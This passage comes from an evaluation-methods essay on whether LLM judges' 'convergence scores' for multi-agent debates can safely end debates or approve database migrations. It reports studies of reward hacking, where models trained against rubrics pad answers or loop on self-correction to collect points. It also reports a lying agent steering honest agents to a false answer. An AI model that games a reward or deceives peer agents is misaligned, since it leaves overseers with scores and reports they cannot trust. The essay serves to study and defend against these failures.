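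The extremal form occurs when optimisation moves the system outside the range where the proxy worked. Among ordinary teams, those that score 0.9 may give better answers than those that score 0.6, because they have settled more of their differences. A team tuned to score 0.99 might do so by having every agent repeat the first answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the behaviour changes sharply.

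In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Easy questions lead to both quick agreement and right answers, but telling the agents to agree sooner raises the score without making any question easier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with length. If informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length will produce longer answers that are no more informative.

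The adversarial form requires someone with a different goal, such as a supplier's agent that might benefit if the migration goes ahead, whether or not it is safe. Agents can write text to influence a judge, and so can people whose documents the agents read.

### Models trained against rubric scores

The clearest evidence of how strong optimisation affects a judge's score comes from reinforcement learning. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and training adjusts the model to meet more of them.

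In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions in this way. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with those of the original model. When given the rubric, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

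In that comparison, the judge used in training was strong and agreed with the three larger models on about 92% of the criteria. The main problem was the rubric, which put about 90% of its weight on rewarding answers for including something and only about 9% on penalising errors or unwanted content.

With a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited criteria that all three larger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when only one was met. The top score in the migration rubric also requires two things, the same action under the same conditions, so a weak judge could make the same mistake there.

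*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar failure to the way rubrics add up points. Training raised a small Qwen model's score on the kind of criteria it was trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. The model had learned to collect easy points, which offset the points it lost by leaving out important advice.

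Counting related criteria only when the answer met all of them recovered about a third of the loss, and a fuller version of the method reached 36.8. A convergence rubric could have the same weakness if it gave separate points for matching votes, matching reasons and acknowledging colleagues. The migration rubric avoids this because an unaccepted condition caps the score at 0.75, whatever else the agents agree on.

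In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on rubric scores learned to correct itself visibly, which raised its score. In 48.1% of its attempts at competition mathematics, it kept rewriting and rechecking its steps, often without finishing. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of the rubric score fell while the total rose, so a team that logged only the total would have missed the decline.

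Training against a rubric can still improve a model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training raised the average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, and judges without a rubric preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue. None of these studies trained a model on convergence, and choosing among a few prompts exerts much less pressure than training. But a convergence rubric is a riskier target than the medical ones because it usually has no criterion for correctness.

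*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the problem by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is a warning. A team that tunes its agents' prompts could do the same with a judge not used in the tuning. This would expose errors peculiar to the first judge, but probably not omissions in a rubric that both judges use. Detecting those omissions requires a measure of success that does not depend on the rubric.

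### Mimosa and an external measure of success

Mimosa, a research system by Legrand and colleagues, uses a judge's score as a target but not as proof of success. For each scientific computing task, a language model designs a team of agents. The team attempts the task, and a judge rates the attempt from 0 to 1 on goal alignment, collaboration, output quality and plausibility. The system averages the four ratings into one score. It then makes one change to the best design so far and keeps the new version only if it scores higher. It stops after ten attempts or when the score reaches 0.9.

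Legrand and colleagues tested Mimosa on 102 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis problems taken from published papers. Scripts compared the results with known correct ones, without using the judge's score.

| Model running the agents | Solved with the first design | Solved after the search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% | 21.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 30.3% |

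DeepSeek's gain is promising but uncertain, because it amounts to about 11 tasks in a single run. For Haiku, the search more than tripled the cost and led to about one fewer solved task. Since the system keeps only higher-scoring designs, the best design's score can never fall during a search. If Legrand and colleagues had reported that score, Haiku would have appeared to hold steady or improve.

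They have not yet measured how closely the judge's score tracks success on individual tasks, so the 0.9 stopping threshold is still arbitrary. They also acknowledge that the judge may reward plausible but wrong answers, and that Claude Opus 4.5 both designed the teams and judged them.

A company could use a convergence score in the same limited way. It could search for team designs that agree in fewer rounds, but judge whether a new design is better only by running the migrations it approves on a test copy and counting how many break the billing job.

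### One deceptive agent among honest ones

An agent can raise the convergence score by misleading the other agents, without addressing the judge. In August 2026, Yan, Yue and colleagues tested this in *When Truth Is Distributed*, using 120 short stories about an object that characters move from place to place. Five agents had to work out where the object ended up. Each saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information. In half the runs, one agent that had seen the final move lied about what happened.

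Yan and colleagues counted the votes of the other four agents after three rounds of discussion. When everyone was honest, at least three of the four chose the right place in 72.5% of runs. With one liar, this fell to 14.2%. In roughly half of the failed runs with a liar, a majority chose the place the liar had suggested, and in the rest the agents reached no majority or could not decide. Teams did much worse with a liar whether they ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5. Grok's teams did best of the three when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied.

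In every run, a second agent had also seen the final move and reported it truthfully. The other three agents mentioned the two reports about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements accepted the liar's version and 25.4% accepted the honest one. This was sometimes reasonable, because in a third of the stories the liar invented a later move, which the honest witness might have been unable to contradict. An agent that trusted both witnesses would then choose the wrong place.

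Most of the damage happened when the agents first read one another's reports. Later discussion raised the share of runs with a correct majority by 10.8 percentage points when every agent was honest. When one agent lied, later discussion raised the share with a majority for the liar's answer by 15.8 points. The agents moved towards consensus in both cases, which would probably have raised a convergence score.

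A false report still did harm after the agent that made it was removed. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the lying agent left before the discussion began. The other agents found the right place in 93 of 120 stories when it left without giving any information, but in only 37 when it left after one false report. Honest agents kept repeating the report. This went beyond the conformity seen in earlier experiments, because the false claim looked like new evidence.

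Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no evidence of their own. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the liar's answer fell by 90%, but correct majorities became rarer too. The observers made the group more cautious but could not tell which witness was lying. The added caution is worthwhile if a wrong action does more harm than a delay, as it does on the live database.

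The stories are artificial, and the liar always held important evidence, so the study does not show how often deception would succeed elsewhere. But a migration debate has a similar weak point if only the operations agent can see whether last night's backup worked. If that agent wrongly reports success, the others may repeat the claim until it appears three times in the transcript. Yan and colleagues recommend separating first-hand evidence from repeated claims and checking where each claim came from. The migration system could record a source for every claim and read the backup log directly instead of relying on an agent's account.

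## What evidence would establish validity

Most of the experiments so far tested judges that rate quality, or used exam questions or scripted debates. They show how a convergence score could fail, but a company that wants to use one still has to test its own judge on its own debates. Suppose the company with the migrations wants to know whether a score of 0.85 is enough to end a debate, and whether it is enough to start a migration with no other check. The company can use one set of labelled debates to test both.

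### Three labels for each debate

The company takes 600 past migrations and has its agents debate each one for the full eight rounds, without a stopping rule. It saves every message. People then add three labels:

- Agreement: two engineers rate the agents' positions with the judge's own rubric, without seeing the judge's score or the outcome.
- Correctness: the company runs each migration on a complete copy of its systems, nightly jobs included, and records whether anything breaks. If the agents disagree, the majority's answer counts.
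- Harm: an engineer who has not read the debate estimates how many hours of work a failure would cost.

The engineers who rate agreement must not know the outcome. Someone who knows that the billing job broke will find doubts in the transcript that another reader would pass over.

The correctness label has to come from outside the debate, because the transcripts cannot reveal an error that all the agents share. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows this formally for agents that search a collection for relevant items and share the same representation of each item. It recommends that people check a random sample of the items that no agent picked. For the company, that means checking a random sample of the migrations that no agent objected to.

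The sample also needs all four combinations of agreement and correctness.

| | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agree | All three approve a safe migration. | All three overlook the billing job. |
| Agents disagree | One agent keeps a mistaken objection. | One agent keeps a correct objection. |

If the agents in the study agreed on every right answer and disagreed on every wrong one, a score that measured only agreement would look like a perfect measure of correctness. If the study had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, each split evenly between agreement and disagreement, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness.

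A random sample will not fill the cells evenly. Among 400 debates like the MMLU-Pro ones described above, about 330 would end in right consensus, 56 in wrong consensus and 13 in disagreement. The company can sample more disagreements, but it must then weight each cell by its natural share when estimating an error rate. It can also plant faults in safe migrations to get more wrong answers. Planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, so they should not count towards the error rate.

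### Repeated scoring

The judge scores every saved transcript several times with the same prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the scoring 50 times for answers to 29 questions. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both are old models, and some of the newer judges in Han and Kim's study hardly changed their scores between runs.

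A reliability figure for one criterion does not carry over to another. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 gave consistent scores for the coherence of news summaries but very inconsistent ones for fluency. So the company has to measure how reliably its LLM judge scores agreement.

An average can also hide instability in the cases that matter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 computer-read tables, three times per version. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the 312 versions, so the median gap between the highest and lowest score was zero. But the judge picked the same best version or versions all three times for only 41% of the tables. The company should therefore count how many debates have scores that cross 0.85 when the judge scores them again.

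*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* recommends varying the prompt's wording before comparing the judge's scores with human ratings. If rewording the prompt without changing its meaning shifts the scores, a good match with human ratings under one wording could be luck.

Reliability is necessary for validity but proves little on its own. Nine of the twelve judges that Sunkavalli tested reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed two. Yet each judge's scores were biased in their own direction, and repeating the scoring makes the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

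### Comparison with human ratings

The next test compares the judge's scores with the engineers' ratings of agreement. Raw agreement between the two can mislead when most debates pass. If the judge and an engineer each pass 90% of debates at random, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 92% of debates, κ is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.56, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 92% suggests.

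Human raters also disagree, so the level of agreement between them is a realistic standard for a judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first filter, because a judge can correlate well with people and still score everything too high. It then classes a judge as human-like if the judge's κ with human raters is within one standard deviation of the average κ between humans (0.801).

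*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 320 tasks in areas such as finance, law and travel, provides a good example of this kind of validation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores each turn of an agent's work for goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. Three experts scored 50 turns from 25 tasks with the same rubrics, which gave 200 pairs of scores. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.912 with the experts' average and a κ of 0.851. The experts' κ with one another was 0.874, so the judge agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with one another.

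The result is fairly solid despite the small sample. Even if only the 25 tasks count as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.81 to 0.96. This is strong evidence that the judge applies the rubric as an expert would.

The process score is much weaker evidence about task success. Over whole runs, its correlation with success was only 0.466, so it explained about 22% of the variation. Successful runs scored 0.945 standard deviations higher on average than failed ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed. Wu and colleagues designed the process score to measure something separate from the outcome, so the weak correlation is not a flaw in the benchmark. But a team that published only the 0.912 could easily lead readers to think that a high score means a good result.

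The experts also read the same rubrics as the judge. If a rubric leaves out something important, the experts and the judge will both miss it and still agree. For a convergence score, a correlation of 0.912 with human ratings would show that the judge measures agreement as the rubric defines it, but it would not test whether the billing job still reads the column.

Agreement between judges cannot replace the human ratings. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of how to evaluate debating systems, found that strong judges often agreed, partly because some came from the same model family. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official results.

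### Edits that should and should not change the score

Human ratings show whether the judge gives the right scores, but the judge might do so for the wrong reason. It might be scoring politeness, for instance, since debates that end in agreement also tend to be polite. Editing a transcript can separate the two qualities. The starting point could be a transcript in which all three agents approve a migration without conditions and for compatible reasons, which scores 1.00 under the rubric above.

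| Edit | Correct score |
|---|---|
| Reword each position | 1.00 |
| List the agents in a different order | 1.00 |
| Have each agent praise the others | 1.00 |
| Have one agent add that the backup must first pass a test | 0.75 |
| Have two agents give reasons that contradict each other | 0.50 |
| Have one agent politely recommend waiting | 0.25 |

The study needs both kinds of edit because a judge that always returned 1.00 would pass the first three rows. The judges of overclaiming in Chen and colleagues' study came close to this, ignoring most of the edits that should have changed their verdict. The polite objection in the last row is useful because a judge that responds mainly to tone will miss it.

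A model asked to reword a position may drop the condition about the backup, and the judge would then be right to change its score. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, avoid this problem by having a program redraw the same data in eight chart styles, so the correct answer cannot change. The three models they tested still gave inconsistent answers for 59% to 73% of the charts. One of their earlier comparisons gave the opposite result because the program had failed to draw some charts properly. The company can use a program to reorder the agents, but a person should read the reworded transcripts.

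In their diagnostic study of debates about city planning and politics, Pitre and colleagues deliberately disrupted whole debates by telling agents to refuse to change their views, to ignore one another, to defer to one dominant agent or to agree too early. They then checked which of their four measures of the debate's process fell. When agents refused to change their views, the measure of engagement fell by 81%, while the measure of how evenly influence was spread fell by only 5%. This specificity matters as much as the fall itself, because a convergence score that dropped equally for a planted objection and for bad grammar would be responding to more than agreement.

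The judge can also quote the objection or condition that lowered its score. Similarly, Oh and colleagues accept some of their judges' scores only after checking that the cited passages appear in the log.

Another edit tests whether the score measures risk. The company keeps the debate the same but changes the target from the test copy to the live database. A valid risk score should change a great deal even though a valid agreement score should stay at 1.00, so a single score cannot validly measure both.

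### AUROC among the debates that pass

The remaining tests use the correctness labels. A score can have a good AUROC over all debates simply because it separates agreement from disagreement. But a system with a threshold of 0.85 acts only on the debates that pass it, so the company should also calculate AUROC among those debates.

In *DiscoUQ* (2026), a count of the agents' votes predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on four benchmarks. Among unanimous answers, which all have the same vote count, the AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. Adding features of the agents' reasoning and stated confidence raised the AUROC for unanimous answers to 0.59 on one benchmark, StrategyQA. A convergence judge also reads the reasoning, so it could do better than a vote count on unanimous answers, but the company cannot assume that it will.

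*Unanimously Wrong* found the same limit on MedQA. Eight answers sampled from one model were unanimous from the start on 746 questions and wrong on 100 of them. The final level of agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.512, while a combination of features describing how the agreement had formed reached 0.696. When given retrieved documents that argued against its unanimous answers, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones, depending on the test. Such a challenge provides information that agreement alone does not, although the model kept most of its wrong answers.

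Khanbayov and Kurban explain when high agreement can guarantee a correct answer. Their condition is that no single wrong answer gets more than 1/L of the wrong votes, where L measures how widely a model's errors spread. No wrong answer can then hold more than 1/L of all votes, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If errors always split evenly over three options, a share above one third is enough. In their chart questions, L was typically 1.33 to 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75%. When agents choose between "safe" and "unsafe", there is only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and even unanimous agreement does not guarantee that the answer is right.

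The score can be safe to use even if its AUROC among passing debates is low. If only one passing debate in a thousand is wrong, the company may not need the score to rank them. But if too many are wrong and the AUROC is near 0.5, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 will not help.

### Calibration in every round

The company can now check how often the agents were right at each score. It has to check each round separately, because a score of 0.9 may mean something different after one round than after five. Suppose 100 debates score 0.9. 68 of them reach that score in round one, and the agents are right in 97% of those. The other 32 reach it in round five, and the agents are right in 75% of those. Overall, the agents are right 90% of the time, so the score looks perfectly calibrated, although it is too low in round one and much too high in round five.

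*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found this pattern in real runs. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. After each step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. On average, this probability was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. A correction fitted to all the steps together cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

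The agents became more overconfident late in the run in all four of the survey's tests, including one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A stopping rule would end the easy debates early, so the company would see late scores only for the hardest ones. That is another reason to collect the data without a stopping rule.

The survey also compared the agents' stated confidence with a baseline that predicted success using only the number of steps taken so far. Two of the tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent had up to 50 steps to finish a chore.

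| Task and model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of step count |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The small advantage on HotpotQA disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better, because failing runs tended to use up all their steps. Llama's confidence was usually higher in the runs that failed. With Gemini on HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked the runs better than the step count, though its probabilities were less accurate. Whether stated confidence or the step count worked better therefore depended on the task and the model.

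The Llama test also shows that an estimate can be well calibrated without being able to rank runs. Recalibration reduced the calibration error to below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498 because the corrected estimate gave nearly the same probability to every run.

### Gain over free signals

A convergence score also has to add information beyond what the company already logs. The logs contain each agent's first answer, the final vote share, the number of agents that changed their answers and the number of rounds, all without another model call. First-round disagreement will be a hard baseline to beat, since it preceded most cases of wrong consensus in the MMLU-Pro debates above.

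One way to measure the gain is to fit two models on part of the data:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × (first-round vote share) + c × (rounds)

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × (first-round vote share) + c × (rounds) + d × (convergence score)

The company uses each model to select the same number of the remaining debates for an engineer to review, then counts the wrong answers the engineer catches. If the engineer catches 40 of 50 with either model, the score adds nothing for this purpose, however well it correlates with correctness by itself.

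Pitre and colleagues' comparison on 100 MMLU-Pro questions suggests that reading the transcript can help predict whether an answer is correct. Consensus among the agents had a rank correlation of only 0.17 to 0.20 with correctness, while a judge's score reached 0.35 to 0.39. The average of the study's four process measures had a higher correlation, at 0.52 to 0.57. These measures track how each agent's answer changes from round to round, but they also use a judge to rate the reasoning, which takes extra compute.

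### Paired replay for stopping rules

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* compares stopping rules by paired replay. It generates each discussion once, up to the maximum of six rounds, and saves every draft. It then applies each stopping rule to the same drafts and records where that rule would have stopped. Two rules that stop in the same round return the same text, so any difference between them comes from the rules. If the company instead ran one set of debates with a rule and another without it, the agents would write different messages in each set, and that random variation could hide the rule's effect or be mistaken for it.

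Replay also takes little compute, because the judge scores each draft once and the program stores the result for every rule that needs it. The study counts the tokens a rule would use in operation separately from the tokens used to measure quality, so that if a rule consults the judge every round, those calls count toward its operating total.

The method tuned its thresholds on 20 questions and then tested the rules on 60 others.

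| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Also consult the judge every round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |

The rule of stopping once the meaning settles looks pointless compared with keeping the first draft, which scored at least as well and took far less computation. A study without the simple baselines would have missed this, because the rule looks good against six full rounds.

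Two rules can differ in quality even when the difference is too small to detect, so the study also included a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin, here 0.02. Of the four rules in the table, only returning the first draft passed. With 60 questions and a noisy quality score, the others could have been slightly worse than six rounds. The same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the drafts and judged them. HotpotQA answers are also short, so there was little for later rounds to improve.

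The study also reports that an ideal rule, which always picks the round with the highest quality score, gains 0.115. It presents this as evidence that each question has a much better round. Part of the gain must be noise, though, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually above the true quality of any round.

The company can replay its 600 debates in the same way, using the correctness labels instead of a quality score. Replay is valid only if the stopping rule cannot influence the messages, so the agents must not see the convergence score. Replay also needs more than 60 debates. If stopping early changes whether the answer is right in 5% of debates, equally often for better and for worse, the company would need about 770 debates to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss in accuracy of more than two percentage points.

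### How many debates the study needs

If a threshold passes n debates and none of them turns out to be wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, so finding no errors in 300 passing debates supports an error rate below about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 ÷ n.

The live database needs an error rate below 0.5%, and showing this takes 598 passing debates without an error, or about 950 with one. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.1% could fail this test by chance, since it would get through 598 debates without an error only 55% of the time. The company's 600 debates could easily show that the score is unfit for the live database, but they could show that it is fit only if at least 598 passed and none of those was wrong.

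The company also needs enough errors to study. If 14.6% of consensus cases are wrong, as in the MMLU-Pro debates, it needs about 340 consensus cases to expect 50 errors, and about 420 to be 95% sure of getting at least 50. Even 50 errors give only rough estimates. If 10 pass the threshold, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 34%, and an AUROC of 0.70 would have an interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.78. Morandi's 40 calibration questions for each benchmark were far too few for this kind of analysis.

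These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Eight rounds of one debate share an outcome, so they count as one case. Repeated debates about one migration are also similar. If the 300 debates cover only 60 migrations with five debates each, and the outcomes for one migration have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of debates is

300 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 100

The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 3%. When the company resamples its data to calculate intervals, it should draw whole migrations rather than single debates or rounds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* did the equivalent on ALFWorld, where 512 runs with Qwen covered 134 different games.

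### Held-out debates and pass marks

As with the frozen reference set, the company should choose the prompt, rubric and threshold on one part of the data and test them once on the rest. Trying ten thresholds on the test debates gives the company ten chances at a lucky result. To keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%, the company would have to limit the risk for each threshold to 0.5%, which would raise the number of error-free debates needed to support a 1% error rate from about 300 to about 530. *Unanimously Wrong* uses this kind of correction in its threshold search. All debates about the same service should be in the same part, or the test will contain cases that the company has in effect already seen.

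Researchers should also set the pass marks before they see the test results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) did this when choosing a judge to detect lies. On each of two 30-item sets, a candidate needed a κ of at least 0.70 with human labels, and at most 15% of the statements it flagged could be false alarms. The researchers labelled the second set only after fixing the judge's prompt. Two candidates passed, and the one they chose, GPT-5.1, had a κ of 0.80 on the first set and 0.83 on the second.

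The procedure is sound, but 30 items are too few to firmly support a 15% limit. If a judge flagged 15 of them and every flag was right, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%.

The table gives possible pass marks for the company's migrations, with the error limit for the live database. Another company would choose different numbers, but it should still distinguish between using the score to stop a run and using it as the only risk signal. A stopping rule that only saves compute can tolerate some errors if a separate check decides whether to act, but a sole risk signal has to pass every test in its part of the table. A result between the last two columns is inconclusive, and the company should not use the score for that purpose until it has more data.

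| Use | Test | Result that supports the use | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Human ratings of agreement | κ of at least 0.70 on held-out debates | κ below 0.40 |
| Stopping rule | Planted objections | At least 90% keep the debate going | Fewer than half do |
| Stopping rule | Accuracy in paired replay | The data exclude a loss of more than 2 points | The data show a loss of more than 2 points |
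| Stopping rule | Cost in paired replay | Fewer tokens than any equally accurate simple rule, judge calls included | A single vote or a fixed number of rounds is as accurate and costs less |
| Sole risk signal | Repeated scoring | At most 5% of debates change between pass and fail | More than 20% do |
| Sole risk signal | Errors among passing debates | Upper bound below 0.5% | Lower bound above 0.5% |
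| Sole risk signal | AUROC among passing debates | Clearly above 0.5, or too few errors to measure | Near 0.5 while errors exceed the limit |
| Sole risk signal | Calibration by round and type of migration | Errors stay within the limit in every group | Errors clearly exceed the limit in any group |
| Sole risk signal | Free signals | The score catches more wrong answers for the same number of escalations | It catches no more |
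| Sole risk signal | Harm | Every action under its control would do similar harm if wrong | Harm varies widely and the score does not reflect it |
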